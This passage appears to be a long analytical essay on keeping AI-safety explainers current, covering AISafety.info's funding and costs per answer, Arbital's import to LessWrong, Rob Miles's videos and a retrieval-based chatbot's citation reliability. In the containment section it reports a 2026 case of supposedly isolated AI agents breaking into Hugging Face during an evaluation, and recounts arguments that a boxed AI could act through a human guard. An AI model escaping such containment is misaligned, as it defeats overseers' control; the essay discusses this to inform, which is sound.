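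A full-time month is about 173 hours, so the fellows earned around $14 an hour. That isn't much pay for people who could explain technical research clearly. The chance to learn the subject with others and get into the field was probably a large part of the reward.

The project's first monthly round-up, *Stampy's AI Safety Info* (2023), listed 23 of the questions answered in the previous month, and the July round-up listed 16. Two questions are on both lists, so there are 37 different questions, of which only seven are phrased as objections, such as "Isn't the real concern misuse?" Most of the others are about what a term means or what an organisation does. Funders who want answers to recurring objections should say so in the grant terms, because writers who choose their own questions will write a lot of explainers.

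Volunteers built AISafety.info's software and had spent about three years on the platform by the time of the first fellowship. Arbital had done the reverse, with a full-time team building software for unpaid writers. Both projects fell short in the work they left to volunteers. AISafety.info had a few hundred answers but an interface that confused some readers, while Arbital had, in Andreev's opinion, excellent software that almost nobody wrote for.

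### What an answer costs

In 2023 the project applied for money on Manifund, a website where donors can fund projects directly. AISafety.info's application, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI to all audiences*, lists the project's previous funding, all of it for fellowships. Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, a small charitable funder, had given about $46,000, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported work on risks to humanity's future, had given $54,000.

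Just after the second fellowship ended, the site had 280 live answers, which works out to about $357 an answer. This almost certainly understates the price of a new answer, because the site had plenty of answers before the first fellowship and volunteers wrote some of the later ones.

The monthly lists allow another estimate. Five fellows cost 5 × $2,500, or $12,500 a month.

| Basis | Money | Answers | Cost per answer |
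|---|---|---|---|
| Both grants, all live answers | $100,000 | 280 | $357 |
| One month's pay, March 2023 list | $12,500 | 23 | $543 |
| One month's pay, July 2023 list | $12,500 | 16 | $781 |
| The same, without the two questions already on the March list | $12,500 | 14 | $893 |

The monthly figures may overestimate the cost of a new answer, since the March list gave only examples and the July fellows also overhauled many old entries. They may also be too low, because there could have been more than five fellows. The application describes a group of five to ten, and $100,000 would pay for forty months of full-time work, or nearly seven people in each round. With ten full-time fellows, the last figure in the table would double to almost $1,800. A funder could reasonably budget $500 to $1,000 for each new answer, including the improvements to old ones.

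Even at $14 an hour, the cost is high because the work is slow. Five people working full time for a month put in about 870 hours, or 62 hours for each of July's fourteen new answers. Most entries are only a few paragraphs long. Some of that time went to old entries and comments for colleagues, but a funder who budgets an afternoon per answer will still badly underestimate the cost.

At the same rate, Arbital's $300,000 would have paid five full-time writers for two years, and at July's pace they would have written about 340 new answers. The comparison is a little unfair, because Arbital's investors were buying part of a company and expected a profit. Still, the money could have greatly reduced Arbital's shortage of writers.

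### Later funding, and who maintains the site in 2026

By the time of the Manifund application, the funding programme Lightspeed Grants had offered AISafety.info another $75,000, enough for ten more full-time fellowships at the old rate. Lightspeed hadn't accepted a larger request for a team of developers. The project had also applied to Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work.

The Long-Term Future Fund's grant report, *May 2023 to March 2024*, lists a later grant of $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that builds or helps to run about fifteen AI safety projects, including AISafety.info. The money paid for the equivalent of 1.25 full-time staff for a year, along with web domains and other expenses. An equal split would give each project about $6,600, less than one fellow's pay for three months. The fund no longer takes applications, and EA Funds' *The Long-Term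 Future Fund has closed* announces a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund.

In its undated appeal, Stampy's AI Safety Info says it usually spends about $12,000 a month, slightly less than five fellows used to cost, and now spends $6,000 with a "skeleton crew". The team asked for $40,000, which it said would last three to four months. In May 2026 the page showed $395, about one day's spending at the usual rate. More articles are last on its list of plans, so even a successful appeal might not have paid for many new entries.

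The 2023 application named the people in charge. Miles was to oversee quality, Steven Kaas led the fellows, someone known as plex managed the community, and Chris Canal was to lead the developers. In March 2026 AISafety.info described its makers only as "a global team of specialists and volunteers", which didn't tell prospective donors or volunteers who was responsible for the answers.

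## Revising answers as AI changes

Maintainers of a set of answers also have to notice when they go out of date. The *Superintelligence FAQ* still includes Alexander's 2016 statement that "No AI in the world can pass a first-grade reading comprehension test". According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

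Even so, the answer holds up quite well. The question was whether it was too early to worry, and Alexander mentioned the reading test to concede that the sceptic had a point. His case is stronger without that concession. But the sentence about the test harms the reader's trust, because anyone who has used a chatbot knows it is false and may wonder what else in the FAQ is wrong.

### Notes on an old text

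LessWrong's editors have kept Alexander's wording and added two notes. The first is the warning at the top. In the second, a paragraph after the reading test, they explain that the post dates from 2016 and that GPT-4 can now write programs and poetry and play chess.

A note like this takes a few minutes to write, and the editor doesn't have to imitate Alexander. It also keeps the FAQ useful as a record of what a well-informed person thought in 2016, and quotations from it in other people's posts still match the text. Other LessWrong posts were still linking to it in May 2026.

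But the notes cover only what an editor happened to notice. In the answer on whether anyone in the real world thinks about superintelligence, Alexander writes, "Two years ago, Google bought artificial intelligence startup DeepMind". The sale was in 2014, but a newcomer reading this in 2026 may think it was in 2024. Near the end, Alexander lists three organisations that "currently" do alignment research full-time. One of them, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024, but the FAQ still links to its website.

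The notes themselves also age. Neither has a date, and the one at the top will eventually need updating because its example of a modern system is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

Small errors last just as long. Commenters corrected two typos, including "village idio", and others pointed out the mistake about petaflops, but all three errors were still there in May 2026 or later. Adding the missing "t" would not have made the text less useful as a historical record, even if the editors perhaps prefer to leave it unchanged for that purpose.

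### Why nobody rewrote it

Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, called the FAQ his "go-to". When somebody asked in 2023 whether it still was, he replied that he still used it for laymen, but he had looked at it the day before and wished there were a more up-to-date one. Ten months later another reader asked whether anyone had written one yet, and called the lack of a replacement "a red flag". This reader suggested that people might be struggling to write a good case because the case was weak.

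Raemon's simpler explanation was that many people had made similar resources, including Stampy, but none filled quite the same niche. He was reluctant to copy Alexander's prose, and he called writing a new FAQ from scratch "a pretty high skill operation". He thought it might be good for Alexander to do it himself. Another commenter guessed that everybody was busy keeping up with current events.

I̶t is hard to infer much about the strength of the argument from this.

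People valued the FAQ for one man's writing, so nobody else could revise it without losing what they liked, and he had no obligation to return to it. Later in the exchange, the sceptical reader made the better point that new explanations aren't worth much if they only repeat Bostrom's book. A rewrite that only replaced AlphaGo with GPT-4 would be open to that complaint. A useful rewrite would also need to draw on what people have since learned from real systems.

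### From a comment to a changed answer

On AISafety.info, any reader can start a revision. *Stampy’s AI Safety Info soft launch* and the June 2023 write-a-thon guide don't describe the whole process in one place, but together they suggest roughly these steps:

1. A reader clicks the edit button in the corner of an answer, which opens its Google Doc.
2. The reader leaves a comment, or suggests new wording next to the old.
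3. An editor decides what to do with it. If people disagree, they can discuss the answer in a thread on Discord.
4. If the answer needs more than a repair, a writer can move the old draft below a line marked "Scratchpad" and start again above it.
5. The new draft goes through the same feedback and review as a new answer.
6. The team puts the new text on the site, sometimes with further changes.

Under AISafety.info's guide, writers could take the fourth step only if nobody else had claimed their document or worked on it much recently. The organisers hadn't yet decided how many months counted as recent, and left two question marks in place of the number.

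At the soft launch, the team ranked the kinds of feedback it wanted, with factual and logical errors first, especially those that weren't obvious, and suggestions for new questions last. That is a good order for keeping answers accurate, but newcomers can't easily recognise an outdated answer, and the specialists who could recognise one have little reason to read an introduction. The team seems to have known this, since it offered to arrange calls with experts about their own fields.

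Readers also can't tell how old an answer is. In a development copy of AISafety.info, neither the off-switch entry nor the entry on keeping an AI in a box has a date. The off-switch entry's wording matches its Google Doc, so the document doesn't contain a newer version waiting for approval. Google Docs keeps a history of changes, but only people with editing rights can open it. Neither entry shows any sign of revision in 2025 or 2026, though an editor could have changed a few words without readers being able to tell.

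A "last updated" date would be only a limited guide to an answer's age. The Alignment Forum, a companion site to LessWrong, has a wiki entry on the same subject, *AI Boxing (Containment)*. In September 2025 the entry still gave 12 September 2020 as the date of its last update. Its edit history shows that the last edit only tidied the "see also" line. An editor had cut almost 3,000 characters in April 2020 and restored most of them that September. Much of the text is therefore older than April 2020.

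The list of related posts under an entry stays current because people tag new posts as they appear. On LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, the list includes a post from November 2025. A newcomer who sees that post could easily assume someone had also checked the explanation above the list.

Some answers need updating much more often than others. An explanation of instrumental convergence may be good for years, but a list of organisations can be wrong within months, as Alexander's is. In the *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* announcement, the team promised "canonical living documents", such as an overview of what each organisation is working on. Bryce Robertson, writing about AISafety.com, a related directory, gives a minimum maintenance schedule and points readers to a correction form on each page. With a schedule, somebody has to check each page even if no reader complains.

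### Arbital's frozen pages

Arbital had the opposite problem from AISafety.info, since people who spotted a mistake couldn't correct it. In the site's last few years, nobody could register or log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. A mirror on GreaterWrong, an alternative interface for reading LessWrong, kept the text available without the delays. But it could only copy existing text, and it lacked many features, including the menu for choosing between versions of a page.

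In February 2025 the LessWrong team moved Arbital's public pages and many of the site's features to LessWrong's wiki. The team planned to redirect arbital.com links there once Yudkowsky had approved the result. Each page's history now includes changes to its summaries and alternative versions as well as its main text. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the team particularly welcomes edits to unfinished pages and to "redlinks", links to pages that nobody has written yet.

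The team sets a higher bar for edits to the best pages, especially those in a single author's voice. This avoids the awkwardness that Raemon felt about Alexander's prose. It also makes the most polished pages, which the team recommends to newcomers, the hardest to change.

The team uses lenses to avoid this problem. A commenter explained that the main problem for any wiki is deciding which edits to accept. They often read Wikipedia pages on subjects they knew well and thought they could write a much better page. But that takes a lot of work, and the editor who wrote the existing page is attached to it and will probably argue for undoing the changes. On LessWrong, they can write a lens in a new tab instead, which leaves the old version intact.

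Readers then choose between the lenses by clicking "like". Lenses appear in order of their likes, so a better version can eventually replace the original. Each like counts as much as that user's strong vote elsewhere on LessWrong. The site's list of concepts also ranks each page by the likes on its most popular lens.

This works best for a large change of approach, such as explaining corrigibility with examples from language models. It is a clumsy way to correct one wrong sentence, because it requires writing a whole new page and leaves the wrong sentence in the other tab.

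Likes also favour older pages. If an old page has a score of 50 and someone writes a more accurate lens today, the new lens starts with no likes, and people who liked the old page in 2025 have no particular reason to come back and compare. At the time of the import, much of the ordering reflected the taste of two people who had gone through the list and liked the pages they thought deserved attention. That is a reasonable way to start, but nobody was voting on whether a page was still correct.

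The scheme depends on having enough readers and writers. The person who explained lenses admitted in a footnote that a wiki first has to solve the problem of "does anyone care about this wiki?" Another commenter asked for a prominent feed of recent changes, arguing that a community of editors would make it their home. Without such a feed, the few people who would appreciate a careful correction may not notice it.

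### Three kinds of ageing

An answer can go out of date because a fact has changed, because its premise no longer describes typical systems, or because events have tested a prediction. Editors need to treat these three cases differently.

Outdated facts are the easiest to find. Alexander's sentence about the reading test, for example, is a factual claim, so an editor can replace it or add the year. The argument around such a claim usually needs little change.

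An outdated premise is harder to spot because no sentence becomes false. In Alexander's example, an AI told to cure cancer weighs only how much cancer it removes, how quickly and how surely. The thought experiment is as valid as it was in 2016, so a fact-checker would pass it. But one criticism is that the example assumes pure reinforcement learning, and few current systems get their goals that way. An editor should say near the start of the answer which systems the example describes, but should not delete it, because developers change their methods and the premise may become typical again.

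Answers that include predictions need the results added beside them. Alexander noted that the fastest supercomputer of 2016 was a hundred times faster than that of 2006, and wrote that if this continued, the fastest in 2026 would be a hundred times faster still. In November 2025 the fastest was El Capitan, at about 1.8 exaflops, roughly nineteen times the speed of TaihuLight, the 2016 leader. To match Alexander's trend, the 2026 leader would need to be about five times faster than El Capitan.

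The error barely affects his argument. He imagined a machine as clever as Einstein that made a breakthrough every five years on AlphaGo's hardware. The same machine would need about nine days on TaihuLight, a little over two hours on a computer a hundred times faster than TaihuLight, and about eleven hours on El Capitan. Two breakthroughs a day would still be alarming, if intelligence scales with computing speed in this way.

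His invented timelines may cause more trouble. To illustrate slow progress, he supposed that computers would be as smart as rats in 2020 and chimps in 2035. He said this was just an example, but a reader in 2026 may take it for a forecast and conclude that he was badly wrong. He could have prevented that by writing "year 0" and "year 15" instead.

| Passage | What changed | Effect on the argument | Repair |
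|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence FAQ*: no AI can pass a first-grade reading test | A fact | The sceptic loses a point | Replace the sentence or add the year |
| *Superintelligence FAQ*: an AI told to cure cancer cares about nothing else | A premise | It applies to fewer current systems | Name the kind of system it describes |
| *Superintelligence FAQ*: the fastest computer of 2026 will be a hundred times faster, if the trend continues | A prediction | Very little | Give the result, including a miss |
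| AISafety.info: a secure software environment may not be safe enough | A prediction | It gains some support | Describe the event and what it doesn't show |

### What happened to the box

The last row of the table covers containment, where events have tested predictions from both sides. Yudkowsky and Soares revisit the debate in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book. They write that fifteen years earlier, sceptics objected that nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom, and that its builders would let it talk only to a few well-trained guards.

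Yudkowsky and Soares repeat their reply from that time. Like Alexander, they say that a sealed-off AI would be safe but useless. If the AI may talk to one person, Alice, and she carries out instructions she doesn't fully understand, she has become its arms and legs. They add that people often mistake this for the claim that a clever AI could talk any guard into releasing it. They believe that too, but their argument doesn't depend on it, so they put Yudkowsky's role-playing games in a footnote.

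They then say that the debate now seems "rather quaint". Companies connect their AIs to the internet, let them run code, and sell products that read people's email. The sceptics were wrong to predict that builders would be cautious. Alexander had expected this in 2016, when he pointed out that AlphaGo was connected to the internet and asked why the first superintelligence wouldn't be.

Yudkowsky and Soares put what developers do under the heading "They won't", and the older argument under "It wouldn't work if they did". This is a good model for revising an answer, because an editor would have to rewrite only the first part if companies became much more careful. Readers can also see how the discussion changed, which they can't do when an editor silently replaces the text.

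The page still has some of the FAQ's faults. "Fifteen years ago" will soon be wrong, just like Alexander's "two years ago". Yudkowsky and Soares also write that AIs don't get internet access during training, but they don't date the claim, and company practice could change at any time.

The word "quaint" may also need another look. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that in July 2026 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Developers evidently still try to keep AIs in a box, at least for some tests, so newcomers have good reason to ask how well that works.

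The incident supports the claims in AISafety.info's *Why can’t we just “put the AI in a box”* that secure software is hard to write and that a contained system might still not be safe enough. It doesn't support the article's more exotic possibilities, such as an AI that sends radio signals by manipulating its own hardware. It also provides little evidence about whether an AI could persuade a guard to release it. The Alignment Forum's entry is about whether anyone could contain an AGI in the long term, and one failure with today's agents can't settle that.

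Editors will be tempted to add events like this one and forget the predictions that failed. Readers who find only successes will reasonably suspect cherry-picking. If editors add a sentence about Hugging Face to an entry on containment, they should also add one to the FAQ about the failed prediction on supercomputers.

### A revision routine

A small team could keep a few hundred answers in reasonable condition with the following routine:

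1. Put the month and year next to every claim about what AI systems can do or what companies do with them. Avoid "now", "currently" and "two years ago".
2. Keep those claims in a separate paragraph from the argument. In the FAQ's answer on whether it is too early to worry, the argument could be: "If machines could go from below human ability to far above it in a year, we would have little time to prepare." That sentence doesn't need a date. Below it, the editor could write: "In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath."
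3. Give each answer a date for its next review and the name of the person who will do it. Six months seems about right for capabilities and company practice, and a year for everything else.
4. At the review, check the facts, then ask whether the main example still describes the systems that readers use, and whether anything has tested a prediction. Record the date of the check even if nothing needs changing, and keep it separate from the date of the last edit.
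5. After a major incident, search all the answers for the subject straight away. An editor who checked the entry on containment in June 2026 would otherwise have left it alone until December.
6. Keep the old version where readers can find it, with a sentence on what changed and why.

Checking an answer costs much less than writing one. An editor who spent two hours a year checking each of AISafety.info's 280 answers from 2023 would need 560 hours, or about eleven a week. At the distillation fellows' rate of roughly $14 an hour, that would cost about $7,800 a year, less than the project usually spends in a month. Rewriting would cost extra, but the team would know which answers needed it.

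## Answering by video and by chatbot

This routine doesn't work for a video, because YouTube doesn't let anyone replace the footage behind an existing link. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so no editor sees the answer before the reader does. Still, a video can reach people who would never open an FAQ, and a chatbot can answer questions that no editor has answered yet.

### Miles's replies to objections

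In *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Communicator*, Liron Shapira introduces Miles as the most popular AI safety teacher on YouTube. Miles gave up a PhD to explain AI safety and has posted videos on it for more than a decade. He also narrates for the animated channel Rational Animations.

Several of Robert Miles's videos answer objections that newcomers raise. His two Computerphile videos on the off switch came out in March and August 2017. The same year he posted "Why Not Just: Raise AI Like Kids?" on his own channel, followed in December 2018 by "Why Not Just: Think of AGI Like a Corporation?" In 2020 he posted "10 Reasons to Ignore AI Safety", which goes through a list by Stuart Russell.

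Miles's corporation video, transcribed in the LessWrong post *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation*, is a good example of how he treats an objection. He starts with a critic who correctly sums up the usual argument that people will one day build agents that can reason about the world in general, and that these may be very good at achieving goals that differ from ours. The critic then points out that corporations are already agents like that, since they can outperform any one person at many mental tasks and they pursue profit rather than the good of humanity.

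According to Miles, people draw different conclusions from this. Some want to control corporations much more tightly or get rid of them. Others think corporations have done far more good than harm, so AI will probably be fine too. A third group thinks we could learn how to control AI from the ways we keep corporations in check. Miles sets aside the dispute between the first two groups and answers the third.

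He agrees that corporations are pretty much agents, although their real goals are messier than profit, and that they are generally intelligent, since they consist of people. But he doubts that they are superintelligent in general. SpaceX can design a better rocket than any one engineer could. But a company that had to win at StarCraft, a strategy computer game, could do no better than hire the best player, because a team of fairly good players sharing one army would lose to a single very good one.

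He also says that a company can collect ideas from all its staff and use the best, but that idea still came from a human. Hiring more people brings diminishing returns. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.85. A hundred times as many people therefore add only about 1.3 standard deviations.

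I think that's a good answer to someone who expects a superintelligence to be no harder to control than a large company. But it understates the value of teamwork, because engineers build on each other's ideas instead of each submitting one. Miles also assumes that corporations don't use AI, since otherwise "the problem gets recursive". That simplification was sensible in 2018, but a newcomer in 2026 may be asking about the companies that build AI and use it in their own work.

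### Correcting and searching a video

Miles chose StarCraft because people could still beat computers at it. About a month after the video came out, DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professional players. The argument still holds, since it needs only a game in which a team can't beat one expert. In a written entry, an editor could have changed the example in a minute. Miles can edit the video's title and description, pin a comment, cut a passage, or list timestamped corrections in the description, but he can't change what he says on screen. For that he would have to upload a new video with a new link and no views, while people went on sharing the old one.

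A follow-up video doesn't solve this, because it may not reach the same people. The first stop-button video has had about 1.4 million views, and "Stop Button Solution?" about 495,000. Some people watch a video more than once, so these aren't counts of viewers, but most people who heard Miles explain why one fix after another fails probably never heard about the approach he found promising. A written entry can put the failed fixes and the promising approach in neighbouring paragraphs.

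Viewers also can't easily search a video for a particular claim. The person who shared *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation* on LessWrong pasted in YouTube's unpunctuated automatic transcript so that the post would at least be searchable. They offered to replace it if Miles had a better one, and the video now has a clean transcript on LessWrong.

A transcript also makes sources easier to trace, because each link can go next to the sentence it supports. Links in a video's description don't show which claim each source supports unless the creator notes when each one comes up. A reading list at the end of an entry has the same weakness.

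### What viewing time costs

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, estimated how much viewing time AI safety channels get for their money. (GiveWell recommends charities by how much good they do per dollar.) For each channel they calculated:

views × video length × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*

*Qa* is the value of the audience, where a person picked at random from the world counts as 1. *Qf* is how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Miles. *Qm* runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how closely the message matches the one you most want people to hear. Abramovitch and Chen divided the result by the channel's costs, including the value of unpaid work, minus any income from advertising and sponsors.

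When creators didn't send their own figures, the pair took view counts and video lengths from YouTube and generally assumed that people watched 33% of each video. Good channels got about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. By comparison, a dollar would pay someone on the average world income to watch for 10 minutes, or buy about 8 minutes of YouTube advertising.

For Miles, Abramovitch and Chen started with about 31.6 million viewer-minutes and a cost of $1 million, or $100,000 a year for ten years. Miles replied in the comments that people had watched his own channel for 46.4 million minutes, and that his Computerphile videos added an estimated 97.3 million. He put his total funding at about $300,000. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include what Miles could have earned elsewhere. The table shows how much the choice of viewing and cost figures matters, using the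 weight of 12 that Abramovitch and Chen gave Miles.

| Cost counted | Viewing counted | Minutes per dollar | With the weight of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | First estimate, 31.6 million | 32 | 379 |
| $1 million | His channel, 46.4 million | 46 | 557 |
| $1 million | With Computerphile, 143.7 million | 144 | 1,724 |
| $300,000 | His channel, 46.4 million | 155 | 1,856 |
| $300,000 | With Computerphile, 143.7 million | 479 | 5,747 |

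The highest figure is fifteen times the lowest and is almost certainly too high, because it leaves out the value of Miles's unpaid time and whatever Computerphile spent on filming and editing. But some of Miles's grants paid for projects other than videos.

The weight of 12 is also hard to defend as a measurement. Abramovitch asked about fifty people, mostly at Mox, a venue in San Francisco, and at a local social event, which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked. All of them mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. This is good evidence that he influenced people who ended up near the field, but little evidence about viewers who had an objection and still held it after watching. The score for conveying a message doesn't show his effect on those viewers either, because Miles's average video is the standard for that score and gets a 1 by definition.

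AI in Context is a newer channel from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Its first big video was about AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might develop. The video cost about $126,000, including staff time. One commenter calculated that it got 36 views per dollar, compared with 7 for Miles on the original figures. A member of the channel's team warned against predicting much from a single success. The same money could have paid for roughly 125 to 250 new written answers on AISafety.info, at $500 to $1,000 each, though nobody knows how many people would have read them.

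Other creators and readers disputed the method as well as the data. Michael Trazzi, who posts short clips on TikTok, said his clips got 160 viewer-minutes per dollar, not 18. Another commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch for an hour, even though the hour-long viewing adds up to more minutes. When a commenter ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, Trazzi's TikTok account came first, with 217 views per dollar.

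*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. They are also a flawed measure of how well a video answers recurring objections, because they don't show whether viewers stayed for the reply. If viewers watch 33% of a video on average, a third of them could be watching all of it, or everyone could be leaving before the second half. A third of the stop-button video is less than seven minutes, and Miles needs all twenty to get through the fixes.

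Despite these doubts, people still use such figures to raise interest in video. Mox's *The Creator Fellowship* cites about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar as a reason to pay twenty people to make AI safety content for three months. Miles himself didn't want to try to maximize his YouTube metrics. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said he was glad YouTube wasn't a source of income for him, because the platform rewards regular uploads more than quality.

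### How the chatbot writes an answer

Miles has to guess which fix a viewer will think of next, but a chatbot can answer the one the viewer types. AISafety.info's chatbot grew out of an earlier tool, AlignmentSearch. In the comments on *Introducing AlignmentSearch*, the tool's developers said they planned to give beginners more detailed answers and suggest further questions to lead them through the common mistakes.

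The fullest description of the later system is by markov (2023), in *AI Safety Chatbot*. It works roughly like this:

1. A program collects articles from chosen sources and stores them in a database, along with details such as the title and author.
2. It cuts each text into passages of a fixed size.
3. A language model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages about similar things get similar lists.
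4. When somebody asks a question, the system turns that into a vector too and picks out the passages whose vectors are closest.
5. It puts those passages into a prompt, with instructions on how to lay out the answer and cite sources.
6. A language model writes the answer from the passages and adds links to where they came from.

If each vector had only two numbers, the question "Why not just unplug it?" might be (0.6, 0.8), a passage about AIs resisting shutdown (0.8, 0.6), and a passage about power cuts (1, 0). A common way to compare vectors of equal length is to multiply the matching numbers and add the results. The shutdown passage scores 0.48 + 0.48, or 0.96, and the power-cut passage scores 0.6, so the system picks the shutdown passage. Real vectors usually have hundreds of numbers or more.

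This kind of search compares meanings instead of exact words, so it could help with Arbital's awkward titles. Somebody who asks why we can't just give an AI rules may get a passage on the "nearest unblocked strategy" without having heard the phrase.

But a passage can closely match a question without answering it. Writers often begin by stating the objection they are about to answer, as Yudkowsky and Soares do on their page about keeping an AI in a box. If a fixed-size passage ended before their reply, it would match a question about boxing an AI but contain only the sceptics' side. The language model might then fill in the reply from its training, and the sentence it wrote would link to a page it didn't come from.

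The prototype had several features for newcomers. Readers could choose among three levels of difficulty, which used the same passages but different prompts. They could hover over jargon to see definitions, as in the site's written entries. According to Stampy's *Alignment Chatbot* (2023), the system also kept track of the conversation, so readers could ask follow-up questions.

In the prototype, the language model always gave the first answer, and the chatbot suggested human-written answers as follow-ups, shown on a darker background. The site later put its human-written entries first. This order is better for recurring objections. A person has already checked the entry on the off switch, for example, so a generated answer could only repeat it or get it wrong.

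### The texts behind the answers

The chatbot's collection began as a research project. In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022) gathered the field's writing because it was scattered across so many places that young researchers struggled to find their way in. Their collection came to 53.5 million words and included 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, 707 alignment papers, 223 Arbital pages and 132 Stampy pages.

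The chatbot's developers then updated the collection and tried to favour quality over quantity. StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset* lists research papers, course readings, selected posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, AISafety.info's answers, and whole blogs, including those of MIRI and some AI companies. It also lists YouTube channels and playlists, so the chatbot may be able to find a claim made in a video that viewers couldn't search themselves.

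StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, the collection's file listing, lists the collection at 10,000 to 100,000 entries. The file of AISafety.info's answers was only 930 kilobytes, or at most about 150,000 words. So text written specifically for newcomers is a very small part of what the chatbot can draw on, and much of the rest is written for readers who already follow the field.

StampyAI warns people who want to train a language model on the collection that its LessWrong posts give too much weight to doom and existential risk. The same bias can affect a search. If nine of the ten passages closest to a question come from people who think a proposed fix is hopeless, the answer will probably make the fix sound hopeless, even if the tenth passage defends it well.

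The collection may also be out of date. The team planned to fetch new articles automatically, and markov wrote that this would always let the chatbot give newer information. But in August 2024 the latest files in the public copy were nine months old. One reader asked whether the chatbot was up to date, because it didn't seem to recognise some sites from AISafety.com's map of the field. The chatbot's database could have been newer than the public files, but readers had no easy way to tell.

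### Whether the citations support the sentences

markov called the chatbot a very early prototype that might give inaccurate or inappropriate information despite its references. AISafety.info likewise warns that it will sometimes make things up, and advises readers to check the sources "when in doubt". This is sensible advice for a researcher, but a newcomer often can't tell which sentence to doubt. A confident sentence with a link after it looks the same whether or not the source agrees.

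The system attaches each passage to its original source, so a link should lead to a real document, whereas a language model writing references from memory may invent them. The document still may not support the sentence that cites it. Measuring this requires counting how many citations support the sentence they follow and how many sentences have enough support from their citations.

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang checked whether the citations given by four search chatbots supported their answers. About 75% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to, but only about 52% of the sentences were fully supported. Kevin Wu and colleagues tested seven language models on medical questions in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025). Even for GPT-4o with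 web search, the cited sources didn't support about 30% of the statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

Neither study tested AISafety.info's chatbot, and both tested models that are now old, so we can't infer its error rate from them. They show that a system can search before it answers and still cite sources badly. Even if each sentence independently has a 90% chance of being properly supported, a six-sentence answer will be fully supported only about 53% of the time.

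AISafety.info's team seems to have collected complaints instead of measuring an error rate. A Stampy form asks users to paste in their question, the generated answer and its citations. This helps developers find particular faults, but it misses any error that a newcomer didn't notice, and nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many answers were fine. The team also kept logs but had no automatic way to pick out the messages that users had meant as feedback.

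An editor could test the chatbot properly by asking it fifty common questions and checking every sentence of its answers against the source. At six sentences an answer and a minute a sentence, this would take five hours and cost about $70 at the distillation fellows' rate. The team could repeat the test whenever it changed the language model or the collection.

### Asking a general chatbot instead

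Newcomers can also ask a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, and most probably do, since they may never have heard of AISafety.info. Nobody seems to have published a test that gives both kinds of chatbot the same "why not just" questions, so any comparison has to rest mainly on how the two kinds work.

In *10 reasons to ignore AI safety*, a blogger asked GPT-4 what it thinks about people who give each of Russell's ten reasons. GPT-4 began its reply to "We will never make AGI" with why somebody might believe that, such as the technical challenges. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell compares AI researchers who say this to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and assures the passengers that the fuel will run out first. GPT-4's opening is fairer to the sceptic, but Russell's comparison makes it much clearer why someone would worry.

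The blogger's wording probably affected the result. If you ask a chatbot what it thinks about people who hold a view, you invite it to describe them. Someone who asks "Why wouldn't an off switch work?" has assumed that it wouldn't, and may get only the arguments for that.

In 2023, the main advantage of AISafety.info's chatbot was that it searched before it answered and linked to what it found. General chatbots can now search the web too, so they may find a critic's paper or a report of a recent incident that isn't in a fixed collection. AISafety.info's chatbot still has the advantage that readers can see which sources it uses, report bad ones and suggest new ones. It can also send readers to an answer that a person wrote.

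For a common question like the one about the off switch, a newcomer should therefore start with the human-written entry and use a chatbot for any remaining questions. A good follow-up is "What is the best argument that designers could build an AI that doesn't mind being switched off, who makes it, and what do critics reply?" Requesting both sides and names makes the answer easier to check.

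## Whether newcomers consult the answers before proposing ideas

Nobody seems to have published a study of how many newcomers read any of these answers before they propose an idea. Researchers would have to find people who have just had an idea about alignment, including those who never post it, and establish what each had read. AISafety.info's team can count visitors but can't tell which of them have a proposal in mind, and LessWrong's moderators read the proposals but usually can't tell what people read before posting them.

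There is some indirect evidence, mostly from LessWrong, though it's weaker than it first looks.

### Visits to AISafety.info

In mid-2023, someone from the project said it had about 20,000 unique visitors a month across its web addresses. The team considered this low and expected much more traffic once Miles had approved the quality of the answers and promoted the site in his videos. The team doesn't seem to have published a later figure, so people outside the project can't tell whether traffic grew as expected.

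In 2025, LessWrong's moderators had about thirty new users to deal with each day, or roughly 900 a month. If AISafety.info was still getting twenty thousand people a month by then, those users would have made up less than 5% of its visitors even if every one had visited the site. The traffic figure therefore doesn't show whether any of them did.

The figure doesn't show when people visited, either. Coutu often linked to entries when replying to other people's posts, which would have sent some visitors to the site after they had already posted. A "unique visitor" is usually a browser, so someone who opened the site on a phone and a laptop probably counted twice. Someone who left after five seconds also counted as much as someone who read ten entries.

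### What the moderators asked new authors to read

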